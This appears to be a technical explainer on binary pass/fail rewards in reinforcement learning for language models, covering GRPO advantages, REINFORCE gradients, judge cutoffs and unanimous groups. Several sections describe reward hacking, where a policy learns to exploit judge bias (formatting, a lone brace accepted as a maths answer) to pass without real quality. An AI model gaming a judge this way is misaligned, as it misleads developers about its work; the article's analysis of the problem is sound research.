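# Why a Pass/Fail Reward Can Still Be Exploited: Judge Bias, Cutoffs and the Expected Pass Rate

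## What is a pass/fail reward, and how does it train a language model?

A pass/fail reward, also called a binary reward, is a training signal that equals 1 if a judge accepts a language model's response to a prompt and 0 if it does not. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a numerical score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent.

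Developers use reinforcement learning late in a language model's training. They first train the model to continue text, which makes it fluent but unhelpful. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then continues with state governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. A model that has also gone through post-training, the stages that turn it into an assistant, answers in two sentences. Lambert divides post-training into three stages. In instruction fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers. In preference fine-tuning, it moves towards answers that people like. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the newest stage, a program checks whether an answer is right.

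Pass/fail rewards became common through that newest stage, because a sum is right or wrong and a program passes its tests or fails them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic grading, describes how developers have since used these rewards in medicine, science and open-ended writing. A fixed program can rarely check answers in those fields, so another language model often grades them.

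### One training step

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) describes a loop shared by many algorithms for this kind of training. The algorithm picks some prompts, has the model generate several responses to each, labels the responses good or bad, and fine-tunes the model on the labelled responses.

Suppose a developer is training a model to write explanations for beginners, and the prompt asks how a vaccine works. The model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and each run samples one response from that distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses. The training program samples eight responses to the vaccine prompt. A judge reads them and passes two, which each earn a reward of 1. The other six each earn 0.

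The program then turns these rewards into weights. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the weight of a response depends on how its reward compares with the rewards of the other responses to the same prompt. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, response i receives the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

that is, its reward minus the mean μ of the group's G rewards, divided by their standard deviation σ. With two passes in eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each passing response therefore gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The program adjusts the policy's parameters to make the two passing responses more probable and the six failing ones less probable, in proportion to these weights. The update carries no information about what a better explanation would have contained. It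 records only which of the policy's own attempts passed.

Real training runs repeat this on a larger scale. The model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned mathematical reasoning from correctness rewards over 10,400 training steps, each using 32 questions with 16 responses per question (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*).

The quantity that rises over such a run is the pass rate, the probability that a response sampled from the policy passes. For a prompt x it is the sum of the probabilities of all the passing responses:

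$$p(x) = \sum_{y \text{ passes}} \pi(y \mid x)$$

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy produces response y. If the judge's verdicts vary from one reading to the next, each response counts in proportion to its chance of passing. The pass rate is also the expected reward, since a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise averages to p.

Developers usually add a restraint. A policy that chases reward freely can lose abilities it had before, so the training objective subtracts a KL penalty, a cost on how far the policy's distribution has moved from the starting model's. (The initials stand for Kullback and Leibler.) The full objective is

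$$\text{expected reward} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence}$$

The divergence is the logarithm of how many times more probable a response has become than in the reference model, averaged over the policy's responses. The coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalized. Guo and colleagues used 0.001, so a response that has become ten times as probable incurs a penalty of about 0.0023, compared with a reward of 1 for passing. They also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the policy's drift but did not keep it close to the starting model.

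### Checkers and judges

The update is calculated the same way whatever produces the 1s and 0s, but different graders make different kinds of mistakes. A rule-based checker is an ordinary program. For maths problems, Guo and colleagues required the policy to put its final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, and the checker compared it with the known answer. For programming problems, a compiler ran the code against test cases. This kind of checker only works for tasks that have a known answer or a test.

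A trained reward model can score more kinds of tasks. It is typically a language model with an extra output that produces a number, which developers train to match judgments of quality. Guo and colleagues trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, with one response in each pair marked as preferred. However, they did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit such models in long training runs.

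A prompted judge is an existing language model that grades by following a developer's written instructions, without further training. In *TruthRL* (2025), the judge receives a question, a prediction and rules for comparing the prediction with the true answer, and it must return a short explanation and a score of 1 or 0. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give their judge a response and documents from the web in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, and the response earns 1 only if the judge finds no contradiction between them. Developers can also fine-tune a language model only to check answers, which makes it a trained verifier. The word "judge" covers reward models, prompted models and trained verifiers, since in each case a model with learned habits does the grading.

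### From a raw score to a verdict

Many judges grade on a scale, and the grade is then converted to a pass or fail. Chen and colleagues describe it as common practice to have a language model rate overall quality from 0 to 10. Suppose the judge of the vaccine explanations works this way, with fractions allowed, and the training program gives a reward of 1 to any response that scores above 7 and 0 to the rest. The number from 0 to 10 is the raw score, and 7 is the cutoff.

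A judge that answers only "Yes" or "No" still has something like a raw score inside it. A language model computes a number, called a logit, for every candidate next word, and a higher logit means a more probable word. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) computes the reward from the judge's logits for "Yes" and "No". A judge that always outputs the likelier of the two words is in effect subtracting the "No" logit from the "Yes" logit and comparing the result with a cutoff of zero. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, models every verdict as the result of comparing a score on an unreported scale with one cutoff. The logits make this a natural modelling assumption.

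The table lists possible raw scores for the eight vaccine explanations and compares the advantages GRPO would compute from the verdicts with those it would compute from the scores.

| Raw score | Reward at a cutoff of 7 | Advantage from the verdict | Advantage from the raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | +1.73 | +1.80 |
| 7.5 | 1 | +1.73 | +0.97 |
| 6.5 | 0 | −0.58 | +0.42 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.58 | +0.14 |
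| 5 (two responses) | 0 | −0.58 | −0.42 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.58 | −0.97 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.58 | −1.53 |

The pass/fail reward reinforces the excellent and adequate explanations equally, and it penalizes the near miss, which scored 6.5, as much as the poor attempt, which scored 3. Training on the raw score would have made the near miss more probable.

### Judge bias and reward hacking

No judge measures quality perfectly. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as a sum of three terms:

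$$\text{score} = \text{true reward} + \text{bias} + \text{noise}$$

Judge bias is systematic, unlike noise, which varies without pattern. A biased judge gives higher scores to responses with features such as length, flattery or formatting, even though these features do not make the responses better. The difference matters for training because, as Gupta and Joshi point out, a policy can learn to trigger an error that depends on a property of the response, but not a random one.

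Suppose the vaccine judge adds a point for headings and bullet points. An explanation that deserves 6.5 then scores 7.5 and passes. It is a false positive, a response that the judge passes although it does not meet the intended standard. A mediocre explanation with bullet points is an exploit, a kind of response that passes because of judge bias rather than merit. False positives can be frequent. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a language-model verifier had a false-positive rate of 33.6%, while a rule-based checker erred only by rejecting correct answers.

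A false positive is a single mistaken verdict, and reward hacking happens when training builds on such mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a shift of the policy's probability towards outputs that raise the measured reward but lower the true one. The paper connects this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Pass/fail judges are also vulnerable. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained policies against judges that accept a lone opening brace as the answer to a maths problem.

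### Why developers choose pass or fail

Pass/fail rewards are appealing partly because they have worked on tasks with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training on rule-based rewards. Chen and colleagues say that such successes in mathematics and coding inspired their own pass/fail reward for factual accuracy. The analogy is imperfect because a 1 from a rule-based checker means the answer matches the reference, while a language model judge gives a 1 to any response it finds good enough, and the score doesn't record why.

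Scales are also hard to use consistently. People differ over what separates a 3 from a 4 on a five-point scale, which is partly why Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) chose yes/no questions for their human-feedback data in *RLBFF*. They add that a reward model trained on comparisons can produce a score like −14.5, which is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. When a pass/fail verdict comes from a raw score, someone still has to choose the cutoff. The judges in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) rate responses from 0 to 10 for signs of reward hacking, but they use different parts of the scale, so each needs its own threshold. Under GRPO, a fixed cutoff requires more consistent scoring across prompts than raw scores do. GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation,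 which cancels any shift or stretch of the raw scores between prompts, whereas a cutoff of 7 works only if a 7 means the same thing for every prompt.

The reason most relevant to exploitation is that a continuous score, which is meant to separate good responses from great ones, also gives different scores to responses that are equally good. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, call this oversensitivity. They asked for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, a question with several correct answers. One popular reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. A player who had won nothing there that year scored −18.8, higher than Farah.

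GRPO magnifies such differences when a group's scores differ in no other way. Eight equally good explanations with raw scores between 8.0 and 8.2 would get advantages as large as if their scores were spread in the same pattern between 2 and 10, and the policy would learn whatever quirk of style separated them. With a cutoff of 7, all eight get a reward of 1 and an advantage of zero. Chen and colleagues make this argument for their reward, which they say resists reward hacking by "avoiding partial credit for stylistic changes".

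### Two flat levels and a jump

The pass/fail reward for a single response is 0 if its raw score is below the cutoff and 1 otherwise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes this shape as "two plateaus with a cliff" and recommends rewards that rise like a ramp. An explanation that improves from 3 to 6 earns no extra reward, and neither does one that improves from 7.5 to 9. Methods that improve a model by small steps normally need a slope to follow, and this reward has none on either plateau, so it seems unable to guide the model toward either better explanations or added bullet points.

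Policies still improve under pass/fail rewards because training raises the pass rate, which changes smoothly as the policy changes. This smooth change weakens the case for pass/fail rewards as a defence against exploitation, and two points are in dispute. The first is whether the cutoff removes the judge's bias or only hides it. The extra point for formatting earns nothing when it raises an explanation's score from 4 to 5, but it earns the whole reward when it raises the score from 6.5 to 7.5. The second is whether outputs cluster just above the cutoff, given that a response scoring 7.1 earns the same reward as one scoring 10.

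## How can a reward with no slope be climbed?

Training changes the policy's parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine how probable each response is. It doesn't adjust a finished response to raise the judge's score. The pass rate has a slope because it depends on those probabilities.

### From verdicts to a gradient

Write θ for the parameters and R(y) for the verdict on response y, which is 1 or 0. The pass rate for a prompt x is then

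$$p_\theta(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(y)$$

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that this sum is linear in the policy. Moving 0.01 of probability from failing responses to passing ones raises the pass rate by 0.01, whatever it was before.

The verdicts are constants in this sum. The parameters affect only the probabilities, which a language model computes with smooth functions. The pass rate therefore has a gradient, the list of its slopes with respect to every parameter:

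$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x) = \sum_{y} R(y)\, \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Suppose a policy can write only two explanations of vaccines, one that passes and one that fails. A single parameter θ sets the probability of writing the passing one through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). When p is 0.25, the slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p), or 0.1875, and raising θ by 0.1 raises p to about 0.269. The two texts and their verdicts stay the same, but the policy produces the passing text more often.

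A real model has far too many possible responses to list, so a training program has to estimate the gradient from samples. It can do so because the slope of a logarithm is the slope of the function divided by its value, so that ∇π = π ∇log π. Substituting this into the sum gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

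The right-hand side is an average over the policy's own responses, so the program can estimate it by sampling responses, collecting the verdicts, and averaging R ∇log π. This is the REINFORCE method. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved that its average update is proportional to the gradient of the expected reward when all parameters share one learning rate.

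The term ∇log π(y | x) is the direction to move the parameters to make response y more probable. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers uses the same direction, and Davis and Recht observe that most reinforcement learning for language models looks like supervised learning on the model's own outputs. The judge only supplies the number that multiplies this direction. The program never differentiates the judge, so the judge can be a neural network, a compiler or a person.

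The formula gives the correct slope for the two-response policy. The slope of log π is 1 − p = 0.75 for the passing response and −p = −0.25 for the failing one. A quarter of the samples pass and contribute 0.75 each, while the rest contribute nothing, so the average is 0.1875, the same slope found above.

Algorithms usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. This leaves the average update unchanged, because the directions ∇log π average to zero over the policy's responses, but it makes the estimate less noisy and gives failing responses a negative weight. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, show that with a baseline of this kind the estimate simplifies, up to a constant factor, to

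$$\hat{p}\,(1 - \hat{p})\,\big(g_{+} - g_{-}\big)$$

Here p̂ is the share of sampled responses that passed, and g₊ and g₋ are the average directions for the passing and failing responses. The update makes the policy's responses more like those that passed and less like those that failed. If the two passing vaccine explanations have bullet points and the six failing ones do not, bullet points become more likely, whether or not they affected the verdicts.

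Estimating a gradient this way takes many samples. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues call the REINFORCE estimator "notoriously noisy" in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026).

### Why the policy has to be random

A policy that always gave the same response to a prompt would have no useful gradient. If a language model always picks the most likely next word, a small change in its parameters almost never changes which words it picks, so the text and the verdict stay the same. The pass rate is then either 0 or 1, and its gradient is zero except at the rare parameter values where two words tie, where the pass rate can jump.

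Robotics researchers have studied the same difficulty, because the outcome of a movement can jump when objects collide. *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2022) analyses a function that equals 1 when θ + w is at least zero and 0 otherwise, where w is random noise from a normal distribution. Averaged over the noise, the function is a smooth S-shaped curve in θ. A program that differentiates the step separately for each sample gets zero every time, because the step is flat on both sides of the jump. The resulting estimate of the slope is wrong, and because every sample gives the same value, the variance is zero and doesn't reveal the error. A REINFORCE-type estimator uses only the function's values, and its estimate of the slope is correct on average.

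In *The problem with DDPG* (2019), Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud observed a training algorithm getting stuck because it had no slope to follow. The algorithm, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient, trains a deterministic policy by differentiating a learned estimate of future reward. The task required only one tiny step to the left, but about 1% of runs still failed after 100,000 training steps, even though random exploratory moves kept finding the reward. In the failed runs, the policy always moved right, where the learned estimate was flat, so the gradient was zero. These runs stayed stuck even when Matheron and colleagues switched to collecting experience with an optimal policy, because the update used the estimate's slope only at the action the policy already preferred. REINFORCE avoids this problem by directly raising the probability of the rewarded samples.

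### The pass rate on a bell curve

The size of the slope depends on how far the policy's raw scores lie from the cutoff. Suppose the scores of its vaccine explanations follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 1, ignoring the ends of the 0-to-10 scale. These are the scores the judge gives, including any bias. With a cutoff of 7, the pass rate is the area under the bell curve to the right of 7:

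$$p = \Phi(m - 7)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The slope of p with respect to m is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff.

| Mean raw score m | Pass rate | Gain in pass rate per point of m |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00003 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.054 |
| 6 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 9 | 0.98 | 0.054 |

When a policy's mean score rises from 3 to 6, its pass rate rises from about one in 32,000 to about one in six, even though a single explanation that improves from 3 to 6 still earns nothing. The slope of the expected pass rate never reaches zero, but at a mean of 3 it is about 3,000 times smaller than at the cutoff, and a small group of samples will almost never contain a pass to learn from.

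Above the cutoff, the slope shrinks again because fewer failures remain to eliminate, and it disappears once every response passes. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a policy that always repeats one passing answer then has the same expected reward as one that produces the full variety of passing answers.

The pass rate also depends on the spread of the scores. With standard deviation s, it is Φ((m − 7)/s). At a mean of 5, doubling the spread from 1 to 2 raises the pass rate from 0.023 to 0.16, as much as raising the mean to 6 would. At a mean of 9, the same doubling lowers the pass rate from 0.98 to 0.84, while halving the spread raises it to 0.99997. More variation raises the pass rate of a policy that usually fails, because more of its responses land above the cutoff by luck, and lowers the pass rate of a policy that usually passes.

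Training can exploit this. Williams derived the REINFORCE update for a unit whose output follows a normal distribution with an adjustable mean and spread. An unusually good output increases the spread if it is more than one standard deviation from the mean and decreases it if it is closer. For a policy with mean 5 and spread 1, every passing score is at least two standard deviations from the mean, so every pass widens the distribution. Williams also found that when the reward has a very flat top, like the plateau above the cutoff, the spread shrinks until worse outputs become extremely unlikely, then stops changing.

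A language model has no separate parameters for the mean and spread of its scores, but training can change both. So the pass rate can rise even if the average response hasn't improved.

### Three sources of smoothing

Williams defines performance as an expected value because the input, the learner's output and the reward can all be random. For a language model, this randomness can come from the choice of prompt, the sampling of a response and the judge's verdict. Each can smooth the pass rate, but only the sampling of responses gives the policy a gradient.

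If a judge's score for the same text varies between readings, the expected pass rate rises gradually around the cutoff instead of jumping from 0% to 100%. Suppose the vaccine judge's scores for the same explanation have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the cutoff is 7. An explanation that averages 6.5 then passes 16% of the time, and one that averages 7.5 passes 84% of the time. Most of the rise happens between averages of 6 and 8. This restores some of the information that the cutoff removed. A near miss now has a higher expected reward than a poor attempt, and an explanation that averages 9 almost always passes, compared with 58% of the time for one that averages 7.1. Far from the cutoff, the noise makes little difference, so an explanation that averages 3 still practically never passes.

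Noise in the judge, however large, cannot replace sampling from the policy. If the policy always produces the same text, a small change in its parameters does not change that text, so the chance of passing stays the same.

Averaging over prompts smooths the pass rate over a training run. Suppose the policy's mean scores on three prompts are 5, 7 and 9. If all three means rise together, the average pass rate rises by about 0.17 per point, which is slower than the middle prompt's pass rate but three times as fast as either of the others. A varied set of prompts is likely to include some near the cutoff at any stage of training, so the average pass rate can climb steadily even while individual prompts switch quickly from mostly failing to mostly passing.

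An average pass rate that looks smooth may still give the policy no gradient to follow. If the policy is deterministic, the pass rate for each prompt is a step function of the parameters. The average over a thousand prompts is also a step function, so its gradient is zero between jumps, even if the steps are small enough to look like a smooth curve.

### What REINFORCE, rejection sampling and GRPO climb

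Training algorithms differ in how they weight the sampled responses. Davis and Recht show that several popular algorithms nevertheless pursue closely related goals when the reward is pass or fail. Each one climbs

$$J_h(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h\big(p_\theta(x)\big)\big]$$

where h is an increasing function of the pass rate and the average runs over prompts. By the chain rule, the gradient for one prompt is h′(p) ∇p, so the derivative h′(p) is the importance that the algorithm gives to a prompt with pass rate p.

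REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 follows ∇p, so h(p) = p. Rejection sampling discards the failing responses and fine-tunes the policy on the passing ones. Both methods sum the directions of the passing responses, but REINFORCE divides the sum by the number of samples and rejection sampling divides it by the number of passes. Since a fraction p of the samples pass, rejection sampling follows ∇p/p, which is the gradient of log p, so h(p) = log p. This match is only approximate if the number of samples is fixed in advance, because some groups will contain no pass. It is exact if the program keeps sampling until it has a chosen number of passes.

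For GRPO, the derivation starts from the advantage, (R − μ)/σ. In a very large group, the mean μ is close to the pass rate p, and the standard deviation σ is close to √(p(1 − p)), the value for a reward that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The advantage is therefore

$$A = \frac{R - p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

and the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] - p\, \mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

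The second term in the numerator vanishes because the directions ∇log π average to zero, and the first is the REINFORCE expression for ∇p. It remains to find a function with the derivative 1/√(p(1 − p)). The derivative of arcsin(u) is 1/√(1 − u²). Setting u = √p multiplies this by 1/(2√p), so the function is

$$h(p) = 2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}$$

Thrampoulidis and colleagues obtained the same function. The derivation leaves out clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can move the policy. It is also only approximate for small groups, for two reasons. Their estimates of the mean and standard deviation are noisy, and, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes, they sometimes contain only passes or only failures.

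The bell-curve example shows how much these functions differ. The next table gives the slope of each objective as the mean raw score rises.

| Mean raw score m | Slope of p (REINFORCE) | Slope of 2 arcsin √p (GRPO) | Slope of log p (rejection sampling) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0001 | 0.024 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 0.054 | 0.36 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.054 | 0.36 | 0.055 |

Under REINFORCE, a prompt with a mean score of 5 has about one-seventh the slope of a prompt at the cutoff, and under GRPO it has almost half. GRPO also gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always passes, while the logarithm gives extra weight only to hard prompts. The logarithm's large value at a mean of 3 is hard to use in practice, because the program would need about 32,000 samples to find one passing response.

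Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to the identity. For a single prompt, every increasing h has the same best policy, and a model flexible enough to pass every prompt with certainty would maximise all of them. But the choice can still determine whether training improves the model. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with a reward of 1 for the right label and 0 for any other. REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from its low initial pass rate, even with many samples per image. A method that approximates the logarithmic objective improved steadily and, given enough samples, closely matched ordinary supervised training.

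These objectives change how much each prompt counts, but all of them depend on the judge only through the pass rate, so a response that deserved to pass gets no extra credit.

### How far GRPO raises the pass rate

None of this guarantees that a full training run ends with a higher pass rate, since the KL penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference model. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses the combined effect in an idealised version of GRPO with no clipping, exact averages instead of samples, and a policy that can be any probability distribution.

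Each round of this process computes the advantages from the previous policy's pass rate and then finds the policy with the best balance of advantage and KL penalty. The solution multiplies the reference model's probability for every passing response by one factor, and for every failing response by a smaller one. In terms of odds, the probability of passing divided by the probability of failing, the pass rate after round n satisfies

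$$\frac{p_n}{1 - p_n} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1 - p_{\text{ref}}} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta \sqrt{p_{n-1}(1 - p_{n-1}) + \varepsilon}}\right)$$

where p_ref is the reference model's pass rate, β is the strength of the penalty and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The exponential is always greater than 1, so the new odds are always higher than the reference model's. Mroueh's theorem says that any pass rate at which the process settles exceeds p_ref, provided that p_ref is neither 0 nor 1. The process does not always settle, and the pass rate can swing up and down between rounds, but the formula keeps it above p_ref in every round.

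If a reference model passes 25% of the time and β is 1, the first round raises the pass rate to about 77%, and later rounds bring it to about 81%. This β is a thousand times the value Guo and colleagues used for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. With a weaker penalty, the pass rate would rise almost to 100%.

Mroueh also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with ordinary GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Its average success rate on the test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. The model barely improved on questions it never answered correctly at the start, as the theory predicts. This gain depended on sampling and gradual parameter updates, which the idealised process leaves out.

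Mroueh presents the theorem as a result about correct answers and working code, but the proof uses only the fact that each reward is 0 or 1. The theorem therefore holds for any set of responses that a judge accepts, including those it should have rejected. Suppose 20% of the reference model's vaccine explanations pass because they are good, and another 5% pass only because of their bullet points. Raising the pass rate from 25% to 81% multiplies the probability of every passing response by about 3.2. The good explanations rise from 20% to 65% of the policy's output, and the exploits rise from 5% to 16%.

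## When does a pass/fail reward stop teaching the policy anything?

The pass rate has a slope whenever the policy sometimes passes and sometimes fails, but training samples only a few responses to each prompt. If they all pass or all fail, each reward equals the group's mean, so GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero, and the update for that prompt is zero apart from any KL penalty.

### How often a group is unanimous

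If each response passes independently with probability p, all G responses in a group get the same verdict with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

In a group of eight, the chance that all the results are the same is 0.8% at a pass rate of 50%. The chance is about 83% at a pass rate of 2.3%, which the vaccine policy has when its mean score is two points below the cutoff, and almost all of these unanimous groups are all-fail. It is also about 83% at a pass rate of 97.7%, where almost all of the unanimous groups are all-pass. When the mean is four points below the cutoff, only about one group in 4,000 contains a pass.

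Real prompt sets contain many prompts near these extremes. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 maths problems with records of how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. They calculated that in 44% of groups of eight, the attempts would all pass or all fail. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 17%, but would require eight times as many attempts per problem. For 11.2% of the problems, all 64 attempts had the same result, so a larger group would probably not help much.

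### The most a lucky pass can weigh

With large groups, GRPO weights the slope of the pass rate p by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. This weight seems to compensate for rare passes, though the small groups used in practice limit the boost. *SoftmaxGRPO* (2026) criticises the weight for overemphasising prompts that the policy has already solved.

Suppose one response in a group of eight passes. The mean reward is 1/8, and the standard deviation is

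$$\sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{8} \times \tfrac{7}{8}} = \frac{\sqrt{7}}{8} \approx 0.33$$

The lone pass therefore receives the advantage

$$A = \frac{1 - 1/8}{\sqrt{7}/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$$

and each failure receives −1/√7, or about −0.38. The general formula for a passing response, which *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives, is √((1 − p̂)/p̂), where p̂ is the share of the group that passed. A lone pass in a group of G thus gets √(G − 1), the largest advantage that a group of that size can give.

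The same number caps the weight on the slope. When passes are very rare, nearly every mixed group contains exactly one, and such a group turns up with probability of about 8p. Bay and Yearick show that the update from a mixed group is σ(g₊ − g₋), where g₊ and g₋ are again the average directions for passing and failing responses. Multiplying the two gives an average update of

$$8p \times \frac{\sqrt{7}}{8}\,(g_{+} - g_{-}) = \sqrt{7}\; p\,(g_{+} - g_{-})$$

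The slope of the pass rate is p(1 − p)(g₊ − g₋), which is almost p(g₊ − g₋) when p is small. The average update is therefore about √7 times the slope, however small p becomes. The same limit applies near a pass rate of 1, where a mixed group typically has a single failure. A formula from Davis and Recht for finite groups gives the values in between.

| Pass rate | Unanimous groups of eight | Weight on the slope, very large groups | Weight on the slope, groups of eight |
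|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 99.97% | 178 | 2.65 |
| 2.3% | 83% | 6.7 | 2.56 |
| 16% | 25% | 2.7 | 2.19 |
| 50% | 0.8% | 2.0 | 1.86 |
| 84% | 25% | 2.7 | 2.19 |
| 97.7% | 83% | 6.7 | 2.56 |

REINFORCE has a weight of 1 in every row. On average, GRPO with groups of eight therefore behaves much like REINFORCE with about twice the learning rate, and gives hard prompts only a little extra emphasis. Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 5% pass rate needs 69 responses to receive 95% of the update it would get from a large group, while a prompt with a 50% pass rate needs 11.

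### Steering towards a 50% pass rate

The weight is smallest at a 50% pass rate, but the update is usually largest there, because the slope of the pass rate contains the factor p(1 − p). *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives four measures of how informative a group is, all of which peak at 50%: the entropy of the verdicts, the chance that the group is mixed, the overall size of the advantages, and the number of pairs of one pass and one failure. A group of eight with four passes has 16 such pairs, compared with seven when there is only one pass.

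The Prefix Sampling method moves lopsided groups towards an even split between passes and failures. When only one or two of eight responses pass, the program has the policy continue from the opening of a passing response. When six or seven pass, it has the policy continue from the opening of a failing response, which makes passing harder. A controller adjusts the length of these openings to keep the new pass rate near 50%, and the update counts only the text the policy writes after the opening.

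Zhu and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. Qwen3-14B reached the ordinary method's best score in 66 hours instead of 133, and Qwen3-32B in 173 instead of 268. The smaller model's best score rose only from 27.4% to 29.5%, so the main benefit was speed. In a maths run with a 4-billion-parameter model, every attempt got the same reward in 51.3% of ordinary groups, compared with 26.8% of groups that started from a chosen opening. Helping only with hard prompts shortened that run from 211 steps to 186, and handicapping easy ones as well shortened it to 110. These comparisons do not include repeated training runs, so some differences could be luck.

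Prefix Sampling still needs at least one passing response to borrow from, and it discards groups in which all eight fail.

### Getting a signal from an all-fail group

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, propose giving every pass an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, regardless of how the other responses in the group did. Training on an all-fail group then makes its responses less likely, which leaves more probability for other responses, including ones that would pass. They prove that the average update from all-fail groups raises the chance that at least one response in a group passes.

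Qwen3.5-9B was trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with four sampled answers per problem. In one run that used group-relative advantages, 69% of the 800 logged groups were unanimous, meaning that all four answers passed or all four failed. If the model had a 25% chance of passing every problem, only 32% of groups would be unanimous. Real problems vary in difficulty, which raises the average because the probability of a unanimous group is a convex function of the pass rate. After 200 steps, accuracy averaged 73.8% over seven runs with fixed advantages, compared with 28.4% with group-relative advantages and 25.5% before training.

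That gap probably overstates the benefit. With groups of eight, the scores were closer, at 85.8% against 81.7%, and on the harder MATH-500 problems the fixed advantages did slightly worse, at 29.3% against 32.3%. The test setup also seems to matter. When Nie and colleagues sampled answers of up to 512 tokens to 200 GSM8K questions, the untrained model already scored 81.4%, and the two trained models scored 93.2% and 85.3%.

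The fixed advantages also do not create a new slope. Their average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(2R - 1)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big] = 2\,\nabla_\theta\, p$$

which is twice the REINFORCE update and vanishes with the slope of the pass rate. An all-fail group shows the policy what to avoid, but there are countless other failing responses, and nothing in the group points towards a passing one. The weakest model in the study, Qwen3.5-2B, did not improve at all.

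Another option is to give partial credit, so that failing responses get different rewards. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two rewards for programs in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. One was 1 only if a program passed every test, and the other was the share of tests it passed. They trained three models, each for 768 updates with 64 problems per update and 16 programs per problem.

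In the main comparison, with GRPO and a 7-billion-parameter model, partial credit sped up early learning, but the advantage faded. At the end of training, 40.9% of programs passed every test with partial credit and 40.6% with the all-or-nothing reward. When the models had 16 attempts at each problem, the all-or-nothing reward did better, with 57.6% against 55.6%. Another model, Qwen3-4B, did better with the all-or-nothing reward on both measures. Using partial credit for the first third of training and then switching did not clearly help either.

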